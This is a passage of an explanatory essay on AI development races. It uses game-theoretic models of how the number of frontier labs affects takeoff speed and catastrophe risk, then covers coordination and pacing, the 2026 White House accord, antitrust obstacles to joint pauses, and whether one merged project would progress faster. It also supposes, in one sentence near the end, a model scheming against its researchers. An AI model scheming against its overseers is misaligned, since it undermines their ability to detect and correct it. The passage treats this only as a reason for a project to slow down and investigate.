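3. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Starting from a chance of 1/N, the lab loses κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) of its chance of winning. As a fraction of everything the lab expects to earn, that is κπ(N − 1)/N, where π is the prize's share of the total value the industry is competing for and protecting.

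The lab accepts the delay if the gain is at least as large as the two costs, so V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that the benefit of a month's delay has to exceed. If a common rule delayed all the labs together, the threshold would be only r, because the whole reduction in hazard would count and no lab's odds of winning would change.

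Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 0.075, which means a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times the rest of a lab's value. Each new lab adds its own value but doesn't change the size of the prize, so π is 3/(3 + N). For three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

| Labs | Discounting and shared hazard, Nr (% a month) | Contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
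|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The takeoff period changes much less than the research share. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slow lab has far more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. Quadrupling research also only doubles the speed at a given level of capability. With four labs, everything except the 5 percent for safety already goes into capability research, so adding a fifth leaves the takeoff period at 14.6 months.

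For a single lab, the formula reduces to r, the same hurdle as under a common rule. In Gan's calibration, this hurdle lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Adding a second lab therefore shortens the takeoff period by about 41 months, a third by about 10 more and a fourth by a little over 3.

### The prize and the shared danger

In Gan's model, labs race because they compete for a prize that favors whoever arrives early, and because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. The number of labs affects both causes.

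With three labs, removing the contest but keeping the danger shared lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 0.75 percent a month. The takeoff period then lasts 55 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 12 percent, close to the 6 percent under a common rule. By this measure, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

However, the contest's share depends a good deal on which cause is removed first. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, with the contest still running, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Gan also reports the average over both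 orders, 65 percent, which is the fairest single figure for the contest's share.

### Where the numbers come from

Most of the figures in the row for three labs are inputs to the model, not findings. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from a forecasting group. The same example supplied a fourth figure, a 40 percent risk if the government caps each company's risk. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The model is therefore not evidence that a real race among three labs would last 18 months, but it does show how the results change when only the number of labs changes.

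The 75 percent figure is near the top of expert estimates. In surveys Gan cites, the median estimate among AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. When Gan refits the model to 25 percent, racing is still faster than a common rule, but the three-lab hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and the contest's average share of the difference in risk falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent the method breaks down, because discounting and shared danger alone would push labs past the assumed research share.

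A more serious problem for the link between rivals and speed is that the first step of the derivation assumes each lab contributes one Nth of a fixed total hazard, so a company's systems become less dangerous whenever another company enters the market. Gan adopted this assumption to isolate how competition changes incentives, and it does that, but it is an odd way to describe a real new entrant. It seems more natural to let each lab's systems keep the same hazard however many other labs exist.

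Gan also works out a version in which each lab counts the same amount of its own danger whatever the number of rivals. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Adding a fourth and fifth lab makes each lab slightly more willing to slow down, because each has less to win when more labs compete for the same prize. The total risk still rises with every lab up to five because there are more dangerous systems in the world, so adding rivals can make an industry more dangerous without making it faster.

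### When extra rivals make everyone more careful

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), even the danger falls once there are more than two rivals. Each player chooses how many restrictions to put on a new technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning a contest, but if any player goes beyond an unknown limit, everybody dies. Polborn, who later worked on the fixed-pool model, gives the historical example of the atomic bomb, which some Manhattan Project physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere.

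All players end up with the same restrictions, even if some care about winning much more than others. A player that is more careful than its rivals can loosen its restrictions without adding risk, because the least careful player already determines whether the limit is crossed. The shared level of restriction therefore depends only on the player that wants to win the most.

A player with no rivals has no contest to win and takes no risk. A second player creates the danger. With a third, a small loosening is less likely to beat everybody else, so there is less to gain from it, while dying is just as bad however many others die too. Surviving does become less attractive when more players share the chance of winning, but only slightly if the prize is small compared with the loss of one's life. In Polborn's numerical example, where winning is worth a tenth as much as survival, the formula gives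 a probability of catastrophe of 6.7 percent for two players, 6.1 for three and 4.5 for five. If a small advantage is ten times as decisive, the figures are 42, 39 and 32 percent.

These figures describe the best equilibrium. Everybody taking the maximum risk is also always an equilibrium, because a player that holds back alone only loses the contest. Polborn also holds fixed how much the most reckless player wants to win, but a newcomer might want it more than anyone already there. If the third player in the first example values winning twice as much as the other two, the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 11 percent instead of falling to 6.1. This seriously limits any argument for letting more companies in, because nobody can screen entrants for recklessness.

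Gan's and Polborn's results look contradictory, but most of the difference comes from one assumption. The reward for a little extra speed depends on the number of rivals in the same way in both models. It is proportional to

(N − 1)k / (N(N + k))

where k is the prize divided by what a catastrophe would take from the player. If k is 3, as in Gan's calibration, this peaks at three rivals. If k is below 1, as Polborn assumes, it peaks at two. Gan's main version then multiplies it by N, because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger, and the result rises with every new rival whatever k is. Polborn has nothing to multiply by, since the player that pushes furthest determines the risk for everyone and bears its own loss in full.

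In one model, all labs are approaching the same hidden threshold, so a fifth lab at the same level of capability adds no danger of its own. In the other, each lab's systems are a separate chance for something to go wrong, so the dangers add up. Both are probably partly true. Labs use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's approach may well exist in others', but the July break-in at Hugging Face came from one company's test environment.

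The value of k depends on who is making the decision. Polborn points out that someone with k above 1 would prefer a coin flip between winning and catastrophe to surviving without the prize, which almost nobody would. A company that counts only its own commercial value could easily have k above 1, because that value is the most it can lose. Its executives and employees could also lose their lives, so k depends partly on whether they consider only shareholders' financial interests or their own survival too.

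Competition can also slow deployment, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find this effect in *AI Safety and Competition*, but they also find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early. Even a firm that delays a launch may still be advancing the frontier internally.

### Going from one developer to five

These models are all theoretical, and none has been fitted to what AI companies have actually done. The best-supported conclusion is that the largest change comes when a second developer enters, as it does in Gan's, Tan's and Polborn's models. A lone developer has nobody to beat. The evidence that further rivals speed up the race is much weaker. They do in most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, and when each lab is responsible for a shrinking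 share of the danger. They may not when they bring their own resources and risks.

The industry now has about five leading American developers. In Gan's main calibration, a merger that reduced five labs to four would not slow AI development, because four labs already race as fast as they can. Development would slow substantially only if further mergers left one or two labs. All labs are also equal in the models, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has nearly three times the computing power of SpaceXAI, so merging the smallest developer into another might matter even less.

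The value of winning can affect the speed of a race as much as the number of rivals does. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams without information, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity offsets doubling the number of teams. In Tan's game, the incentive to go first disappears if the winner has to share the prize equally. When Gan makes early arrival half as decisive, three labs take 29.4 months over the takeoff period, longer than two labs take in the original race. Letting customers switch easily to a later, better model could make early arrival less decisive.

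A person who wants slow progress therefore has some reason to prefer a monopoly to an unrestrained race, but much less reason to prefer three developers to five. Even the case for monopoly depends on the rivals being unable to agree on a common rule. In Gan's model, three labs under such a rule take 69 months, the same as one lab alone.

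## Whether rivals can slow down without merging

In Gan's model, three labs under a common rule develop AI as slowly as a monopoly would, so slow progress is possible in principle with several developers. The usual objection is that independent developers can't hold back together because each gains by racing, whatever the others do. Whether that is true depends mostly on how dangerous racing is and how soon rivals would notice it.

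### Two kinds of race

Suppose two labs each decide, once, whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets 0. If either races, there is some risk of a catastrophe that costs each lab 30. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the lab that finishes first gains 10 and the other loses 10. A lab that races alone always finishes first, and two racing labs have equal chances. One lab's average result is then:

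| | 10% risk of catastrophe | 50% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival paces | 6 | −10 |
| It paces, its rival races | −12 | −20 |
| Both labs race | −3 | −15 |

At a 10 percent risk, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whether its rival paces (6 instead of 0) or races (−3 instead of −12). Both therefore race and get −3, although each would get 0 if both paced. A promise to pace does not change this unless somebody can punish a lab for breaking it.

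At a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the labs are in a coordination game. A lab still does better to race if its rival races, but if its rival paces, it now does better to pace too (0 instead of −10). Mutual racing and mutual pacing can each last, and to choose pacing, each lab needs confidence that the other is really pacing. With these payoffs, the game becomes one of coordination once the risk passes 25 percent. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 90 instead of 30, that threshold would be 10 percent, so people who agree on the probability of catastrophe but not on how bad it would be can disagree about which game the labs are playing.

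Tan's argument that the catastrophe cancels out uses only the bottom two rows of the table, where the rival is already racing.

### How two firms can pace each other

Real labs can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this case with two firms. Each firm picks a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

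Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. A firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g when it races than when it keeps level with the threshold. If both firms give up that extra speed, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. If only one firm gives it up, that firm loses more, (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising hazard. There are three regions:

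- **Only racing.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster.
- **Both possible.** Between the two losses, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the coordination game.
- **Only pacing.** If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A leader then gains by slowing down even against a rival that never will, because the danger disappears until the rival catches up.

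In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. When the firms start level at the threshold, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that will race regardless, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. Slowing down leaves it better off only if the rival also slows down after catching up.

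In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits. Only then do both advance with the threshold. Pacing therefore makes the two firms more equal, because the leader has to give up its lead.

A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. So does patience, if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. Faster safety research also helps. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets pacing firms advance almost as quickly as racing ones, and in the model this second effect is at least as large. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it races forever, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present. Companies that put off pacing for too long could therefore lose the chance.

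The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and would pace more readily if they counted the harm to everyone else. On the other hand, they always agree on where the threshold is. Real companies may disagree, and one that sincerely thought its models were safe would look to its rivals as if it had started racing. The model also has only two firms, so it can't show how much harder pacing would be for five.

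### How soon rivals find out

None of the three regions contains a prisoner's dilemma. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival responds. If both firms would rather slow down than race, the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep them from speeding up.

This changes in another version of the model, where a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret for the whole lag, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the rival can't catch up. In the middle region, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. With a longer lag, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would still prefer pacing but neither can trust the other.

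How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers from the earlier example but a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that pacing lasts unless a secret racer has time to build a lead worth about 36 percent in extra profit. At a hazard of 0.6, near the bottom of the middle region, a lead worth about 4.5 percent is enough to end the pacing.

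Companies have capable systems that they keep out of sight, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to let an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their internal research. One benefit is that rivals have less reason to race when they can see a company holding back.

### What one lab can achieve alone

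A company can also slow down without waiting for anyone else. In Gan's three-lab calibration, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent if one lab cuts capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.06 percent, the share that a common rule would set. The same limit on all three labs would lower the probability to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves 27 percent of the common rule's benefit. A lab that cuts research only to 10 percent achieves a similar share, 30 percent, of what that limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

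Part of this benefit comes from the two rivals slowing from 50 to 35 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen only to about 61 percent.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up, because its restraint has two opposing effects on them. Each rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But a month's head start is also worth more to a lab with a reasonable chance of winning than to one with hardly any, which gives rivals a reason to speed up. Gan shows that when one of N equal labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if it is less.

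With two labs, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, it is 3, exactly the value Gan assumes, so a small change doesn't affect the rivals and only a large one makes them slow down. With five, the prize would have to be more than 15 times the rest of a lab's value for rivals to slow down, which seems unlikely. (In Gan's main calibration, five labs are already racing as fast as they can, so they couldn't speed up anyway.) Unilateral restraint therefore looks less promising when there are more developers.

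Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period. They can't say "we will stay slow as long as you do," which is what makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether companies can see each other's research speed and respond within months.

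### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused frontier work twice in 2026, in August and again from September into October. These pauses were too short to be a good test of unilateral restraint. In Gan's calibration, falling a month behind lowers a lab's odds against each rival by about 7 percent, so a company can risk a brief pause even if a long one would set it too far back. OpenAI also kept competing in the meantime. On September 29 it presented new products, including a personal assistant (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

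It is unclear whether any rival slowed down in response. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had delayed a training run, but the delay may have been unrelated to OpenAI. The best publicly available model kept improving through the autumn on the index Raschka used, although new releases mostly reflect research from before the pauses.

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support. In a coordination game, such statements could help each company believe that the others would pace. But they are weak evidence of what a company will do, because even a lab that intends to race wants its rival to pace. In the table above, at a 50 percent risk, a racing lab gets −10 if its rival paces and −15 if its rival races, so it has good reason to endorse pacing.

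Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," according to Basu. That might matter more than an endorsement if it makes the company more patient. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who will also want a return.

The nearest thing to a joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed this one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding." Each company agreed to four layers of control:

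1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start."

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could make the race somewhat safer if audits led labs to spend more on safety. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs increase the share they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace.

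Outside auditors could also help in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, by showing each company what the others are building. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so an auditor might know that a company had started racing while its rivals knew nothing about it.

### Whether competitors may legally agree to slow down

Companies that wanted a firmer agreement would have to deal with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the rule of reason. But they usually skip this weighing and condemn agreements that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. A joint pause in AI development looks a lot like a restriction of output.

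The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Four versions, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, are the basis of the legal analysis by Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
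| Companies sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a safety test | Considerable |
| Each company agrees separately with the same auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Uncertain, with some chance that a court would weigh the benefits |
| A law requires companies to pause | None |

The companies could best defend a pause through a shared auditor by comparing it to sports. Courts have accepted that some products exist only if competitors agree on certain limits. College football teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. This defense would be stronger if the auditor were independent and its tests left little to anyone's discretion.

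The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe would probably be legal, since the firms never sign an agreement and only react to each other. According to Felstead, courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as an antitrust violation. But the firms also need to see each other's unreleased capabilities, and exchanging commercially sensitive information is itself an antitrust risk. Antitrust law may therefore be less of an obstacle to pacing than to the information sharing that would make pacing last.

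Felstead discusses ways Congress could reduce the risk. One is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research projects the rule of reason and lets them limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. The act doesn't cover restrictions on supplying a product, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses with specific safety triggers. Another is to exempt sharing information about the risks of frontier models from antitrust law, as Congress did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. This exemption would help companies check on each other but would not authorize a pause.

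Regulators could act sooner than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. The old guidelines protected joint research if at least three independent rival efforts remained, which would be little use for a pause that has to include every frontier developer. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan before they carry it out. But neither guidelines nor a favorable answer would stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the next administration could take a different view.

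Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. A coordinated slowdown is harder to fit within that law, and AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Companies would not need an exemption if a law required them to pause, but a government would then decide when development stops.

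## Whether one pooled project would be faster than several

Most racing models predict slower progress with a single developer, because it has no rivals to beat. But these models mainly describe how hard developers try, and a merger also changes what a developer can do. The merged company would have all its predecessors' chips and researchers, so it could hurry less than they did and still advance faster.

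Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "a single project" to mean that only one organization in the West does pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. This would require either the existing developers to merge or the government to shut down all but the leader. Rules that make several developers seek approval for their training runs don't count.

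Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose a single project because of the power it would hold. Pooling the West's computing power would speed up such a project. More bureaucracy and less innovation would slow it down, and so might China, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how large each effect would be, so they don't predict whether a single project would be faster overall. A rough calculation can show how large the losses would have to be to outweigh the gain from pooling.

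### What three labs would gain by merging

Suppose there are three equal labs, and each lab's research pace is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses for research, as in Gan's model. If each lab's pace is 1 and the labs learn nothing from each other, the frontier also advances at 1. A merged lab has three times the computing power, so its pace is √3, or about 1.73.

Either lower productivity or a smaller share of computing power for research could cancel this gain. If researchers in the merged lab get more than 42 percent less done with the same resources, the merged lab is slower than each lab was before. If the labs used to give research half of their computing power, the merged lab is also slower once that share falls below about 17 percent, a third of what it was.

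Smaller losses can together have the same effect. If productivity falls by 25 percent, the pace drops from 1.73 to 1.30, and a fall in the research share from 50 to 30 percent is then enough to cancel the rest of the speedup.

The square root is a convenient guess. If pace grows with computing power raised to some other exponent, the results for three labs are:

| Exponent | Pace after the merger | Productivity loss that cancels the gain |
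|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 28% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.73 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 54% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 67% |

The critical research share is a third of the old share in every row, because at the critical share the merged lab uses the same amount of computing power for research as a single lab did.

Real labs are unequal, so a merger's effect on the frontier depends on how much it adds to the leader. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If they all used the same share of it for research, the square root rule implies that a merger of all five would advance at 1.87 times OpenAI's pace. OpenAI and SpaceXAI together would reach only 1.16 times, and a 14 percent loss of productivity would cancel that gain. Mergers between large developers may add more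 to the leader's pace now, because Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

The developers also have plenty of computing power they could move into or out of research. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI, so research got about 60 percent. It is doubtful that a merged lab would keep research's share that high. In Gan's model, a lab with no rivals cuts it to well under 1 percent, but the labs in the model slow down because they fear a catastrophe, and a real company might not share that fear.

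### Returns to scale in AI research

The exponent on research effort might be below 1 because researchers try the same things at the same time, which economists call "stepping on each other's toes." *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for a similar penalty. But both papers assume an exponent for research within a company, and neither measures it from actual lab mergers.

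The most thorough recent review of the evidence is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes existing estimates of how well computing power can substitute for researchers as inconclusive. As an easy way to learn more, the paper suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. Doubling both is close to what a merger would do, so a merger may run into fewer bottlenecks than a large purchase of chips, because the merged lab gains researchers as well as computing power.

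A merger's boost would probably also fade. Cunningham and colleagues start from a growth model in which progress gets harder as the technology improves, so a one-time increase in research effort raises the pace only for a while. In the long run, the merged lab keeps a head start equal to the time one lab would have needed to triple its resources, which is one year because they assume that research effort triples every year. With their other central estimates and the square root rule, half of the extra speed is gone after about ten months.

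A temporary boost could still matter a great deal during a takeoff period of a year or two. The boost might not fade at all if AI contributed enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that this would happen if each extra point on a capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the recent figure is about 9 percent and rising.

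### How much work the labs duplicate

If three labs merged, they could train one flagship model instead of three, but the saving would be small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. At that share, three labs like OpenAI would free less than 7 percent of their combined research computing power by training one model of the usual size instead of three. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small part of research spending at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

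Most of the rest goes to experiments, because frontier developers have many plausible ideas and must test which ones work. Rival labs probably repeat many of each other's failures, since companies seldom tell competitors what didn't work. A merged lab could avoid some of this repetition, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Labs also learn from each other without merging, by hiring each other's researchers, reading what others publish and studying rival products. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a handful of frontier labs that train similar architectures on similar data, with researchers who move around the same few organizations. This shared learning reduces what a merger would add. If each of the three labs in the example benefits from half of the other two labs' research, it already has the equivalent of two labs' research. Merging then raises the pace by only 22 percent,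 and an 18 percent fall in productivity would cancel that gain.

### Running one very large project

A productivity loss of 18 percent, or even 42, is plausible. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post pointed out that a lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to fix old code. A badly run organization with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. With several companies, the best-run one tends to determine the pace of progress, and a single project is unlikely to be run as well as that.

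This selection effect can remove much of the gain by itself. Suppose the three labs differ in productivity, with paces of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The frontier then moves at 1.3. If the merged lab is only as productive as the average, its pace is 1.73, a gain of 33 percent instead of 73 percent.

In reply, one of the authors tentatively agreed that a single project would more likely slow progress than speed it up, but said that learning it would have "lots more" computing power could change that view. Merging the five American developers would give the project 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that these developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a government could gather more than a merger would. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a US national project could gather about 27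 million H100-equivalents. That would be a much bigger change than a merger, and most of the increase in speed would come from taking or buying chips that now do other work.

Another reader, John Wentworth, thought the post had left out the most important consideration, that centralization would probably slow AI down massively. Davidson and Hadshar had treated bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink America's lead over China, but it is an advantage for somebody who wants more time for safety research. One of the two accepted this but didn't want to slow AI that way, because bureaucracy also makes people worse at safety research.

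Other readers disagreed about whether centralization would speed up AI development or slow it down. One guessed that it would bring advanced AI sooner. Another replied that a single project could more easily stop and investigate if its researchers saw signs that a model was scheming against them. This is a different and better reason to be slow, because the project would slow down when there was something to find out.

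### Fewer approaches

Readers also argued about historical examples. One asked whether centralization had slowed the US nuclear program. The reply was that the Manhattan Project had no Western competitors to replace, so it could only speed things up. That isn't quite right, because Britain had its own bomb program, Tube Alloys, which it merged into the American one in 1943. Fusion power was offered as a better comparison. On this account, many small fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money and progress became very slow.

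A skeptic answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that fusion's difficulty probably led to its centralization. The reply was that these advances arrived over decades, yet the recent fusion companies appeared all at once. About half of those companies use designs other than the tokamak, many of which date from the 1960s, and somebody could have tried the new superconductors in the 1990s.

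The exchange doesn't settle what held fusion back. The fusion example is mostly about a funder choosing one approach, and a pooled project doesn't have to choose only one. The Manhattan Project worked on plutonium and several ways of enriching uranium at the same time, because nobody knew which would be ready first.

The value of variety depends on how different the labs' approaches are. Suppose three labs try unrelated ideas, each with a 30 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. A merged lab that put everything into one of the ideas would have to raise that idea's chance of success from 30 to 66 percent to do as well. But if all three labs were trying the same idea, and it would work for all of them or none, a merger would lose nothing. Because today's frontier labs are similar, as *Pathways to AGI* complains, merging them would sacrifice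 less variety than merging three very different labs.

Size itself may make developers cautious. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that labs with the most computing power tend to stick to proven recipes, because a failed gamble costs more when the training run is larger. Labs with less computing power have to be efficient, so they try riskier ideas. That is how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came up with a memory-saving attention method and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. A pooled project would have the largest training runs, which might make it more cautious, but it could also afford more of the expensive experiments that show whether an idea still works at scale.

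The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) makes the broadest case for variety in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, arguing that centralized systems are good at improving a technology that people already understand but bad at finding the next one. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research aimed at better processes. Japan then fell behind when innovation shifted to software. The Soviet Union put its microelectronics industry in a planned city, Zelenograd, and missed the computer revolution. In the United States, by contrast, antitrust cases opened markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated, and new companies grew in them.

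These comparisons are only loosely relevant to a merger of AI labs. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in far more than its number of computer companies, and a single American AI project could still buy from competing suppliers and hire from universities. But Frey's distinction is useful. Pooling should help if AI progress mostly comes from scaling up known methods, while variety matters more if progress depends on new ideas.

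Frey's evidence that new ideas matter is that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles, while smaller programs that search for solutions passed 20 percent. That evidence is out of date. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, had already scored about 76 percent on the original version of ARC in December 2024. The improvement came partly from a new training method and not only from scale, which fits Frey's argument, but the method came from one of the largest labs.

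### Whether a company without rivals still innovates

Even a well-run merged project with many approaches might not try very hard. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason in 1962. Suppose a company with no rivals earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $16 billion from a better one. The better model is worth only $6 billion a year to the company, because the other $10 billion replaces income it already had. A newcomer might earn just $12 billion a year from the same model, since it would have to compete with the old one, but all of that would be new income, so the newcomer has twice as much to gain from developing it. Economists call this the replacement effect.

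A merger strengthens the replacement effect. When three labs compete, a new model from one lab draws many of its customers from the other two. After the labs merge, those customers are already paying the merged company.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the result can reverse if the newcomer is a real threat. If the company in the example expects to be left with $2 billion a year after the newcomer succeeds, developing the better model first is worth $14 billion a year to it, more than the newcomer would gain. The replacement effect would therefore be strongest if the government shut down all of the project's competitors, and weaker if the project still faced competition from startups or China.

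Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite of Arrow in 1942, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. He thought large companies with market power were the main source of progress because they could pay for research out of their profits and expect to keep the rewards. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post similarly argued that a single AI project would have more money for development, because it could charge far more than its running costs and pay researchers less, since they would have nowhere else to go.

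Only half of Schumpeter's argument applies to AI companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors pay for most of the labs' spending, so the labs don't need monopoly profits now to do research. But investors expect profits later, and might invest less if competition were certain to eliminate them.

### The inverted U

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four coauthors tried to reconcile Arrow and Schumpeter with a model in which the effect of competition depends on how close companies are in technology. Companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, so more competition makes them try harder. A company that is far behind innovates mainly to catch up and share the profits, and more competition leaves less profit to share. As competition increases, innovation therefore first rises and then falls, following an inverted U.

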